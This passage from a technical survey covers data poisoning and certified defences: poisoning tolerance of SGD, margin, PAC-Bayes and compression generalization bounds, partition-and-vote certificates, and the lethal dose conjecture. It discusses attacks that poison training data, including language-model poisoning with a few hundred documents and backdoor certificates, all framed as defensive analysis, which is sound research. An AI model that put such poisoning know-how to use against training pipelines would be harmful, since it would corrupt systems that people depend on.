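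The learning-curve form gives a similar result for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch. Without poison, Wang and colleagues' analysis gives an error of the order of 1/(γ²n), up to logarithms and averaged over the course of training, for every network above a minimum width. A vote of such networks has an adversarial risk of the order of η/γ², and adding more weights doesn't make this guarantee worse. The logarithms make the bound much weaker, though. With γ = 0.1 and constants ignored, it is over 60% when one example in 100,000 is poisoned and about 9% when one in a million is. The minimum width is also very large, since it grows as 1/γ⁸, which is 100 million ReLUs for γ = 0.1 before any logarithms.

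Wang and colleagues analyse a single network trained on all the data, and an attacker who wants to raise its overall error. They start with convex problems, such as training a linear model, where they show that the damage to SGD is proportional to the average size of the disturbance per training step. No algorithm can do better in general. If the total disturbance over n steps is of order √n, the damage is no larger than the error from having only n examples.

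SGD provably still learns two-layer networks in three regimes, called A, B and C. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. S is the total distance the attacker moves the inputs.

| Regime | What the attacker does | Tolerated poison | Width h | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Moves some inputs and keeps their labels | S up to γ²√n, and no input by more than γ/√k | Between 1/γ⁸ and n/(γ⁴S²) | 1/(γ²√n) |
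| B | Moves every input slightly and keeps the labels | Each input by up to 1/√(hk) | At least 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) |
| C | Flips labels at random | About √n flipped labels | At least 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) |

These tolerances are small. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each. If each image had length 1 and γ were 0.1, regime A would allow the images to move by about 2.4 in total, and no single image could move by more than 0.004. In regime B, a network of the minimum width would tolerate changes of about four millionths of an image's length. None of the regimes covers an attacker who replaces whole examples, and in regime C the attacker doesn't choose which labels to flip.

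All three regimes limit how wide the network can be. The limit is explicit in regime A. In regime B, the tolerated change shrinks as the network gets wider, and Wang and colleagues note that the condition on label flips in regime C has a similar effect. The limit in regimes A and B arises because the proof's bound on how much a moved input can change the loss grows with √h. A different proof might avoid this limit, so the theorems don't show that very wide networks are more vulnerable.

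Experiments suggest that very wide networks can be more vulnerable to poisoning. Wang and colleagues trained convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR10. As the networks got wider, test accuracy kept improving on clean data, but on poisoned data it rose, levelled off and then fell, in all three regimes and on both datasets. They also trained linear models on MNIST with up to 60,000 examples. Once the corruption level passed about 250, the damage became noticeably harder to overcome by adding data. This is close to the √n ≈ 245 that the convex theory predicts.

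These networks were deeper than the theory allows, and Wang and colleagues point out that natural images don't satisfy the margin assumption. It is also unclear whether width itself is responsible or whether any very large network would behave the same way. Later experiments on language models don't show that larger models are simply easier to poison. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents as the models and their training data grew.

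## Which data-dependent bounds give informative numbers for large networks?

For deep networks, bounds based on short descriptions or held-out data are tighter than margin bounds, and some come within about ten percentage points of the measured error. The known margin bounds usually exceed 100% error, even on clean data. Many of the tighter bounds apply only to a compressed copy of the network, and none of them limits the effect of targeted poisoning on a single network.

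### Margins in deep networks

In a multiclass network, the margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any prediction. A margin is therefore meaningful only relative to how much the network can magnify differences between inputs.

Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky published a bound in 2017 that corrects for this. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, restate it alongside several relatives. For a network with L layers, and without constants and logarithms, the true error is at most the share of training examples with margin below γ, plus

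(B / γ√n) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) × (r₁^(2/3) + … + r_L^(2/3))^(3/2).

- B is the length of the longest input and n is the number of examples.
- γ can be any margin. A larger γ shrinks this expression, but more training examples then count as errors.
- sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLUs never magnify differences, so the product limits how far the output can move when the input moves by 1.
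- rᵢ measures how far layer i's weights are from reference values fixed in advance, such as their values before training, divided by sᵢ.

The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested the bound on AlexNet, an image classifier, using MNIST and CIFAR10 with both true and random labels. The bound rose and fell with the actual gap between training and test error, so it was larger for random labels, whereas a bound based only on the hypothesis class would be the same for both.

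However, the bound can be too large to be informative. For ten layers with rᵢ = 10, 50,000 examples, and γ equal to B, the expression is already 141% if no layer lengthens any vector, so that every sᵢ is 1. If every sᵢ is 2, the product of the spectral norms is 1,024 and the expression rises to about 145,000%. Ledent and colleagues describe such bounds as vacuous by large margins. Bazinet and colleagues calculated a different norm-based bound, from 2023, for a network with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR10, and got about 4 × 10²¹ percent. They attribute this to the usual training loss, which keeps decreasing as the weights grow.

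### Objections and replies

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that loose constants are not the only problem with these bounds. In their experiments, weight norms grew with the number of training examples, so some bounds got worse with more data while the test error fell. They also constructed examples in which a learner does well but uniform convergence can't explain why. Uniform convergence means that sample error and true error are close for every rule in some set at once, and most of the classical theory relies on it.

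A linear example similar to theirs shows the difficulty. Each input has one informative coordinate, equal to +0.0224 or −0.0224 depending on the input's label, and 100,000 coordinates of random noise that together form a vector of length about 1. The learner takes 1,000 examples, adds the inputs labelled +1, subtracts those labelled −1, and uses the result as the weights of a half-space.

On a new input, the informative coordinate contributes 0.5 towards the correct answer and the noise contributes about ±0.1, so the learned rule is wrong less than once in a million inputs. On a training input, the noise also matches its own copy in the weights, which adds another 1. Reversing the noise in every training input, while keeping the labels and informative coordinates the same, changes this matching contribution to −1. The total is then about −0.5, so the learned rule gets all 1,000 reversed examples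 wrong.

The reversed sample was as likely as the original. A bound that holds for nearly all samples and for every rule this learner typically produces must therefore allow a difference of almost 100% between sample error and true error, so restricting the bound to those rules doesn't help. The margin bound for half-spaces is vacuous here too, since (R/γ)² is about 2,000 and there are only 1,000 examples.

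Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in 2020 that uniform convergence can still be used indirectly. They apply it to a simpler surrogate for the learned rule, then compare the two. In the example above, the surrogate could be a rule that uses only the informative coordinate. There are only two such rules, one for each sign, so uniform convergence is easy to prove for them. The learned rule agrees with the surrogate on nearly every new input. I find this reply convincing, but applying it to a real network still requires finding a good surrogate.

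Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings and compared over 40 measures that researchers had proposed as explanations of test performance. Norm-based measures predicted generalization poorly, and for some of them, networks with worse scores tended to generalize better. Measures of how well a network tolerates small changes to its weights did better. The study undermines the claim that small norms explain why networks generalize, but it doesn't refute any theorem, because a bound can be valid without ranking networks correctly.

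Ledent and colleagues try to improve on norms by using the rank of the weight matrices. A matrix of rank r responds to only r independent directions in its input, and training a deep network tends to produce matrices close to low rank. Their proof counts parameters for the few directions that each matrix stretches strongly and uses a norm for the rest. For a network of fixed width W, depth L and rank r, the required number of examples grows as WrL² instead of W²L².

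Low rank tightens the bound, but often not enough to make it informative. Ten layers of width 1,000 have about ten million weights. With 50,000 examples and ignoring constants, simple parameter counting allows a gap between training and test error of up to 4,500%. If every matrix has rank 10, the low-rank bound reduces this to about 630%. Ledent and colleagues also replace some of the spectral norms with the sizes of the network's internal signals on the training data, which are usually much smaller than the worst case.

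### Judging the representation instead of the weights

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, leave the weights out of the calculation. They use the network's last hidden layer, which turns each image into a list of numbers, and classify a new image by a vote among the training images with the most similar lists. If this nearest-neighbour classifier does well and usually agrees with the network, the network must do well too.

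They divide the training data into five parts, train a network without one part, and use that part for testing. Three measurements bound the error of the original network trained on all the data:

- how often the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong on the held-out part
- how often it disagrees with the network trained without that part
- how often that network disagrees with the original network on separate unlabelled images

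The original network can be wrong only if at least one of these happens. For a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the measurements on CIFAR-10 were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Allowing for sampling error gives a bound of 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the bound is 44.6% and the test error is 19.4%. A small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 gets a bound of 99.3%, because its representation is poor and changes a lot when part of the data is missing.

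They also report a bound of 23.1% for ImageNet, but it covers only a nearest-neighbour classifier built on a frozen, pretrained network, not that network's own predictions.

Göring and colleagues found experimental evidence that this representation matters for generalization. During training, they added a penalty that pushed images of the same class apart in the hidden layers. The networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their test accuracy fell towards chance. The penalty could have harmed generalization in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that the nearest-neighbour measurement captures the whole cause.

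### Short descriptions and PAC-Bayes bounds

Another approach counts how many bits it takes to describe the learned rule. The code for describing rules must be fixed before anyone sees the data. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a code in which no complete description is the beginning of another. If rule h takes C(h) bits, the values 2^(−C(h)) then add up to at most 1.
2. For one rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that its true error exceeds its error on n examples by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²).
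3. Allow each rule a failure probability of δ × 2^(−C(h)). Solving for t gives a penalty of √((C(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).
4. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's true error is at most its training error plus its penalty, including the rule that the learner picks.

Suppose a rule takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, to describe, and n is 50,000. At 95% confidence, the penalty is √((5,545 + 3)/100,000), or about 24 percentage points. To reduce the penalty to ten points, the description must be at most 180 bytes. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has about 1.65 million weights. Storing each at 16 bits gives a penalty of more than 1,300 points.

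PAC-Bayes bounds generalize this to random rules. The code becomes a prior, a probability distribution over rules fixed before seeing the data. The learner outputs a second distribution, the posterior, and draws a rule from it for each prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior, replaces C(h) ln 2. If the posterior spreads evenly over one thousandth of the prior's probability, the divergence is only about ten bits, however many weights the network has. A network that tolerates noise in its weights can have a wide posterior and therefore a small penalty.

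Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this idea in 2017 to guarantee an error of at most about 17% on MNIST, where the measured error was about 2.5%. By 2021, María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a bound of about 2.3% where the measured error was 1.4%. Both bounds cover networks with random weights, not the usual networks with fixed weights.

Adding noise to the weights can reduce accuracy substantially because the last layer is often sensitive to it. In one test by Göring and colleagues, noise reduced a network's accuracy on CIFAR10 to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier using the same noisy network's hidden layer still got 84% right.

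A good prior can make it possible to describe a large network in few bits. Madras and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and treat the prompt as the learned rule. Their prior is the probability that a language model assigns to each prompt after a short introduction to the task. For hate-speech detection with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" takes about 25 bits to describe, while a longer prompt optimized for accuracy takes about 120. With 160 examples, the short prompt has an error bound of 47% and a test error of 11%. The bound applies to the original model when used with that prompt.

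Learners can also use part of the data to choose the prior, as long as they calculate the bound on the rest. The base model is also part of the prior. If Gemini's training data included the public hate-speech dataset, the prior would depend on the examples used to calculate the bound, and the guarantee wouldn't strictly apply.

### Three recent bounds and the models they cover

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, February 2026) gives a bound for two complete language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal signals as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They record which features appear on 6,250 short text sequences. Then they restrict the autoencoder to those features, feed its output back into the language model,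 and measure the loss on 70,000 other sequences of 32 tokens each.

The loss is the average number of bits needed to encode the next token, so lower is better. Mixing the model's predictions equally with random guesses keeps the loss bounded. The table shows how the parts of the bound add up.

| Part of the bound, in bits | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the restricted autoencoder | 7.37 | 6.43 |
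| Difference from the original model | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Allowance for unrecorded features | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for the choice of features | 6.96 | 6.49 |
| Other sampling error | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Total | 14.84 | 13.60 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 |

The bound covers the original models because it includes the loss difference caused by the autoencoder. But it's weak evidence that sparse features explain generalization. GPT-2 used all but 177 of the 24,576 features in the dictionary, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal bound the number of possible selections with an inequality that is very loose here. An exact count reduces the penalty from 6.96 bits to about 1.4, so most of the original penalty comes from the inequality and not from the complexity of the model. The total falls to about 9.3, and the corresponding total for Gemma is also about 9.3.

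They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound, less than 8 bits for GPT-2. They aim to connect performance to internal structure, but the bound still relies on held-out text and gives no direct information about what the model learned from its training data.

Bazinet and colleagues also bound the error of the original network, but through a surrogate. They train a simpler model that has a good error bound of its own, then measure how often the two models disagree on unlabelled examples. The original's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement. They tested this on a small convolutional network for MNIST (0.5% test error) and a ResNet18 for CIFAR10 (5.8% test error).

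| How the surrogate gets its error bound | Original's bound, MNIST | Original's bound, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Short description | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Dependence on a few selected training examples | 3.9% | 57.1% |

The best surrogate uses ordinary held-out testing. For the short descriptions on CIFAR10, pretraining used half the training set, and the part described afterwards took about 30 bytes. Bazinet and colleagues note that this part improved the pretrained model little or not at all. In effect, this bound also comes mostly from testing a model on data it hasn't seen.

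The bound also adds the surrogate's error to its disagreement with the original, so it counts an example twice when the surrogate is wrong and the original is right. The short-description surrogate had a test error of about 15%, so it must disagree with the original on at least 9% of images. The bound therefore couldn't fall below about 24%, even with unlimited data.

Bazinet and colleagues used surrogates with trained parts of about two kilobytes to bound the error of DistilBERT and GPT-2 classifiers that label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The bounds for the original classifiers were below 50%, the error rate of random guessing. The same method can compare two models when neither has a useful bound of its own. Bazinet and colleagues used it to show that the best versions with weights rounded to four bits disagreed with the originals on at most about 2% of reviews.

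In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026), Zhu, Alur and Kang apply short descriptions to a language model with four billion weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is right, for example by running code the model wrote. They first train a teacher in the usual way. A student then learns to imitate the teacher by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The base model is fixed in advance, so its four billion weights add nothing to the description.

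For mathematics, the student's changes take 7,726 bits, less than one kilobyte, and there are 456,285 training problems. The main penalty is

(1 + 1/√64) × √((5,355 + 18 + 4) / 912,570) = 8.6 percentage points.

The 5,355 is 7,726 × ln 2, and the two small numbers cover the code's overhead and the confidence level. The factor in front accounts for the randomness of the student's answers, which Zhu and colleagues sampled 64 times per problem. They measured accuracy on only 4,096 of the training problems, which adds another 2.2 points to the gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore about 11 points below the measured accuracy. For database queries, 2.5 million training examples reduce the gap to about 6 points.

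The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the base model's measured accuracy across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guarantee covers the compressed student, not the teacher, and the student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The guarantee also assumes that the base model hadn't already learned from the training problems, many of which come from a public collection released in 2024.

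A test set gives a tighter guarantee with less effort. With 4,096 new problems, Hoeffding's inequality puts the teacher's true accuracy within about 2 points of its measured accuracy, at 95% confidence. But the description bound needs no held-out data, which is useful when an attacker may have tampered with the training set.

### Average error after poisoning

Suppose a bound holds for all rules at once on the honest sample, with a penalty that depends only on the rule and n. The attacker then replaces up to ηn examples. Each replacement can hide at most one of the learned rule's mistakes, so its error on the honest sample is at most its error on the poisoned sample plus η. This gives

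true error ≤ observed error + η + penalty.

The bound holds even if the attacker saw the whole honest sample and influenced which rule the learner chose, because it covered every rule before the attack. If some rule in the class is perfect and the learner fits the poisoned sample at least as well as that rule does, the true error is at most 2η plus the penalty, which matches the earlier limit for untargeted attackers.

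If an attacker had replaced 1% of the mathematics problems, the student's guaranteed accuracy would be one percentage point lower, or about 12 points below the measured accuracy. This holds only if the attacker did not use those problems to influence the base model.

The spectral margin bound also holds under poisoning in the same way. It uses the learned network's own margins rather than the margin of the clean distribution, and replacing ηn examples changes the share of examples with margins below γ by at most η. The defender must fix the maximum input length B in advance, since the attacker could remove the longest inputs. Poisoning may also make the weights larger and the bound more vacuous, but not false.

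Bounds that rely on held-out data are more vulnerable to poisoning. The method of Göring and colleagues requires the held-out part to be independent of the network trained on the other parts. An attacker who sees everything can break this independence by choosing fake examples for the training parts that help the network memorize the held-out part. The network then appears more accurate than it is, and simply adding η may not correct for this.

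A prior chosen from poisoned data has the same weakness. The guarantee depends on choosing the prior without knowledge of the examples used to calculate the bound. An attacker who knows those examples can steer the prior towards rules that happen to fit them. Such a rule looks accurate and has a short description even if it does badly on new data.

A defender could in principle include the attacker's choices in the description, but even one arbitrary fake image would make the description too long. A single CIFAR10 image takes 24,576 bits, while a penalty of ten percentage points with 50,000 examples allows only 1,440 bits.

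The bound on average error remains valid with a poisoned prior, provided the attacker did not know the evaluation data. If someone poisoned a base model before anyone drew the evaluation examples, the prior is still independent of those examples, though it may be a bad prior.

| Bound | Model covered | What the attacker must not have influenced using the evaluation data |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Compressed student | The base model |
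| Madras and colleagues | Original model with the chosen prompt | The base model and the prior |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Original network | Both models when measuring disagreement, and any pretraining of the surrogate |
| Göring and colleagues | Original network | The networks trained without the held-out part |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Original language model | The language model and the autoencoder |

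The simplest way to meet most of these conditions is to collect trustworthy evaluation data after training. The defender can then measure average error directly, no matter how the attacker poisoned the training set.

### Targeted error after poisoning

Even knowing the average error exactly doesn't tell us how much harm targeted poisoning can do, because the attacker can cause the learner to pick a different rule for each target. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and a million training examples, so each input appears about 1,000 times. An attacker who can replace 1,200 examples (0.12%) can relabel every copy of almost any chosen input. A learner that fits the sample then gets that input wrong and the other 999 right.

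The learned rule has an average error of 0.1%, whichever input the attacker chooses. If the true rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, naming one exception adds about ten bits. The penalty is about 1.9 percentage points with or without the exception, and the bound correctly guarantees an average error of at most about 2%. But the attacker can force an error on nearly any test input, so the adversarial risk is close to 100%.

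Partition and vote can turn bounds on average error into a bound on adversarial risk. With 7ηn blocks, at least six sevenths of them are unaltered, and every method described here works normally inside an unaltered block if any extra data are trustworthy. The defender calculates an error bound for each block's model and takes the average of all these bounds, b. The defender doesn't know which blocks are unaltered, but can still limit the share of vulnerable inputs:

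1. As before, an input is vulnerable only if at least 5/14 of the models trained on honest data would get it wrong.
2. The attack that produced the observed data may have altered 1/7 of the blocks. At least 5/14 − 1/7 = 3/14 of all the models must therefore come from unaltered blocks and get the input wrong.
3. The errors of the models from unaltered blocks add up to at most b times the total number of blocks. By Markov's inequality, the adversarial risk is at most b ÷ (3/14), or about 4.7b.

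In the earlier example of 350,000 CIFAR10-like images in seven blocks, the defender could train a ResNet-50 on each block. If every block gave the 12.4% error bound that Göring and colleagues report, one poisoned image could force an error on at most about 58% of test images. That is still a weak guarantee, though better than the 90% error of random guessing among ten classes. If the defender somehow knew that the clean test error was 4.3%, the 58% bound would fall to 12%.

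## What can be certified about a single prediction?

A defender who uses partition and vote can count the votes on one input and prove that the prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed up to a certain number of training examples. The largest number that can be proved this way is the prediction's certificate. Calculating it requires no VC dimension, margin or learning curve, and it holds for any data distribution. But it guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so the prediction may still be wrong.

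### Counting the votes

Suppose a bank splits its loan records into 1,000 separate blocks and trains one model on each. On one application, 700 models vote to approve and 300 to reject. Adding or removing one record changes only one block, so it changes at most one vote. Each vote that switches from approval to rejection cuts the lead of 400 by two, so 200 switches produce a tie.

If approval wins ties, the attacker needs 201 changes and the certificate is 200. If rejection wins ties, 200 changes are enough and the certificate is 199. In general it is

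⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and a rival label, t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two labels, the certificate is the smallest value over all rivals.

Replacing a record counts as two changes, because the old record may be in one block and the new one in another. The certificate of 199 therefore covers only 99 replacements. If the attacker can't influence which block a record goes to, for example because blocks depend only on a record's position in a fixed list, each replacement affects one block and the certificate covers 199 replacements.

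Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced this certificate in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They assign each image to a block using the sum of its pixel values as a hash. They also sort the examples and fix the random seed before training, because the proof requires an unaltered block to produce exactly the same model every time.

The bank can compute certificates from poisoned data. If the records it received differ from the honest ones by at most 199 additions and removals, the honest records would have led to the same decision.

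### Certificates for image classifiers

Certified accuracy at r changes is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and whose certificate is at least r. Levine and Feizi measured it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of about 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset and attack | Blocks | Images or labels per block | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
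|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any change | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST, any change | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |
| GTSRB, any change | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 50 | 1,000 | 89% | 91% | 25 |
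| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 1,000 | 50 | 76% | 89% | 392 |

On MNIST, models trained on 20 digits each are right half the time, but their vote is right 93% of the time. For half the test images, the vote withstands changes amounting to 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, which is much harder, the vote with 50 blocks is right on 70% of images. Göring and colleagues' ResNet-50, a stronger network trained on all the data, gets about 96%. The median CIFAR-10 certificate is nine changes, which covers only four replaced images out of 50,000 because each replacement counts as two changes.

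Counting the models' votes on each image guarantees more than their average error can. If nine of the 50 blocks are altered, an attack can succeed on an image only if at least 16 of the models trained on unaltered blocks also get it wrong. Each model is wrong 44% of the time, so Markov's inequality doesn't rule out the attack succeeding on every image. The vote counts show that at least half the images are safe.

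The loss of accuracy nearly disappears if the attacker can only flip labels. Every model can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own block. With 1,000 blocks, the vote is right on 89% of CIFAR-10 images and the median certificate is 392 flips, or 0.8% of the labels.

### Better ways to vote

Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a random subsample, so one example may be used to train several models. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) used bagging to certify 91.1% accuracy on MNIST against 100 changed training examples. They also proved that no larger threshold can be certified without assumptions about the base learner. Levine and Feizi point out that these certificates hold only with high probability and that the median certificate is smaller than with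 their own method.

Certificates for single inputs allow the attacker to use a different poisoned dataset for each input. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead computes how many predictions one poisoned dataset can change. It also uses hashing to choose each model's training subsample, which limits how many models any one example can affect.

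*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) makes the blocks overlap by splitting the data into small buckets and sending each bucket to several models. A poisoned example then reaches several models, but the attacker can't pick them individually, and some may already vote for the rival label. This requires training several times as many models.

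A plurality vote also discards information from models that vote for neither of the top two labels. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model votes for one of those two. Suppose 400 of 1,000 models vote for "cat", 350 for "dog" and the rest for eight other animals in roughly equal numbers. The lead of 50 gives a certificate of about 25 changes. If 200 of the remaining 250 models rank "cat" above "dog", the second round ends 600 to 400, which gives a certificate of about 100. The defender must also check that the attacker can't eliminate "cat" in the first round or replace "dog" with a stronger opponent, but here either would take more than 150 changes.

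The run-off raised certified accuracy by up to about five percentage points on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Combined with better-trained base models, it beat the previous best method by as much as 27 points. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues still described partition-based methods, including this one, as the state of the art against general poisoning.

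### Looking inside the models

Vote counting assumes that one altered example is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop this assumption for label flips. If ten models vote 7 to 3 and the runner-up wins ties, vote counting certifies the prediction against one flip. But if changing any model's vote takes at least 50 flips, the attacker needs at least 100 to change two votes, and the certificate rises to 99. When the number of flips needed varies between models, finding the set of votes that takes the fewest flips to change is a knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly.

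The analysis finds how many label flips each model can withstand by using very wide networks with strong regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. In the simplest two-class version, the network's score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, and each weight measures how similar a training example is to the test input. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the predicted class. Counting these flips until the score changes sign gives the exact certificate.

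On CIFAR-10, 10 blocks gave a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 blocks. On MNIST, 12 blocks gave 356 and 1,200 blocks gave 82. Some CIFAR-10 predictions of a single network trained on all the data withstood 1,000 flips, while counting the votes of 1,000 models can never certify more than 500. The medians leave out misclassified images, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above, but they show that splitting the data into many blocks can lose some of the robustness of a good base model.

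The exact certificates apply to infinitely wide networks, which a network of ordinary width only approximates. For CIFAR-10, the network had only one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and its inputs were features from a separate pretrained model.

Other recent work covers different kinds of data and attack:

- *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) certifies pretrained models that learn new classes from a few examples. With three poisoned examples, certified accuracy was 96% on CIFAR-FS and 92% on Tiered-ImageNet, two image benchmarks for this task. The CIFAR-FS figure is about 1.6 times that of partition and vote.
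- *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates from differentially private training. Some of them cover attackers who alter both the training data and the test input.
- *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition and vote to networks of linked items, where examples aren't independent. It assigns each link to a block by the features of the two items it connects, so that altering one link affects only one block.

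### What the guarantee costs

Training many models need not take more computing time than training one. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) split 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, into as many as 16 blocks and trained a network on each. They made the networks narrower as the number of blocks grew. Training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours, while training one wide network on all the data took 5.3 hours. But classifying the 50,000 validation images took up to eight times as long.

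The harder problem is that each model is trained on so little data. Even a unanimous vote of sixteen models can certify a prediction against at most eight changes to the training data, and each model already has only about 80 pictures per class. Wang and Feizi estimate the number of models a dataset can support by dividing its size by the number of examples one model needs.

This drawback would be very hard to accept for a large language model. Certifying a prediction against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to attack their 13-billion-parameter model requires at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Each would train on about 520 million tokens, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

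A defender could instead share one pretrained model and divide only the fine-tuning data into blocks. The certificate then covers only the fine-tuning data, because an attacker who poisoned the pretraining data can influence every vote.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit that would apply to every defence. For a given input, let n be the smallest number of honest examples from which some learner finds the most likely label with a fixed probability, say 70%. They conjecture that, if the training set has N examples, an attacker can reduce any learner to random guessing on that input by changing a number of examples of the order of N/n. (For each problem they specify which learners count, since one that ignores the data might output the right label by luck.)

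Partition and vote tolerates about this many changes. With N/n blocks, about 70% of the models are right, and a vote of 70% to 30% gives a certificate of about 0.2 × N/n. If the conjecture is true and the base learner needs as few examples as possible, no defence can do better by more than a constant factor. Wang, Levine and Feizi applied this idea by training the base models on automatically altered copies of the images to make them more data-efficient. This roughly doubled the number of changes the vote could withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB at similar accuracy.

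The limit on poisoned examples depends on the input. Ignoring constants, in a dataset of ten million examples, the prediction for an input that takes 100 examples to learn could withstand 100,000 poisoned ones, but only ten if the input takes a million examples to learn.

Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for three kinds of problem:

- There are k kinds of input and k labels, and the learner has to find out which label goes with which kind. This takes on the order of k examples, and poisoning a share of order 1/k defeats any learner.
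- There are m inputs with unrelated labels, as in the hard distributions behind the dη bound. Here n is of order m, and the lethal share is of order 1/m.
- Each of k classes forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. Here n is of order k/Δ and the lethal share is of order Δ/k, where Δ is close to 0 if the input is almost as near to another class's centre as to its own.

An experiment by Levine and Feizi with the digits 1 and 7 resembles the matching problem with k = 2. A specialized version of their method classified 95.5% of the test images correctly. For each of these predictions, it certified that flipping up to 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels would not change the result.

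More generally, suppose two distributions call for different predictions on an input, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Telling the distributions apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples. An attacker can make data from one look like data from the other by changing, on average, a share δ of the examples. When δ is small, the right prediction on that input is therefore slow to learn and easy to poison.

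The conjecture also requires the reverse, that every input that is slow to learn has a close rival. Parity rules are a counterexample. Each input is a random string of k bits, and the label says whether a hidden set of positions contains an odd number of 1s. A learner that treats all such rules alike needs about k examples before it can do much better than guess on a new string. But any two such rules disagree on half of all strings. With enough data, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements stays right until the attacker replaces about a quarter of the examples, however large k is. For k = 1,000, the conjecture puts the limit on the order of 0.1%. Finding the best rule may take far too long, but the conjecture sets no limit on computing time. So N/n can't be the limit for every problem, though it may be a good guide for images.

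The conjecture concerns targeted attacks. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that it may overestimate untargeted attackers.

### Stable predictions and correct predictions

In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) certify that a prediction is correct, not merely stable. Their guarantee assumes that the target function belongs to a class the learner knows (the realizable case).

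Suppose the bank has 10,000 records. Among the rules in the class that approve a certain application, the best one disagrees with 20 records, and among those that reject it, the best disagrees with 180. The bank approves the application, and this is correct unless an attacker replaced at least 180 records. If the attacker replaced fewer than 180, the true rule disagrees with fewer than 180 of the records the bank received, so it can't be one of the rules that reject the application.

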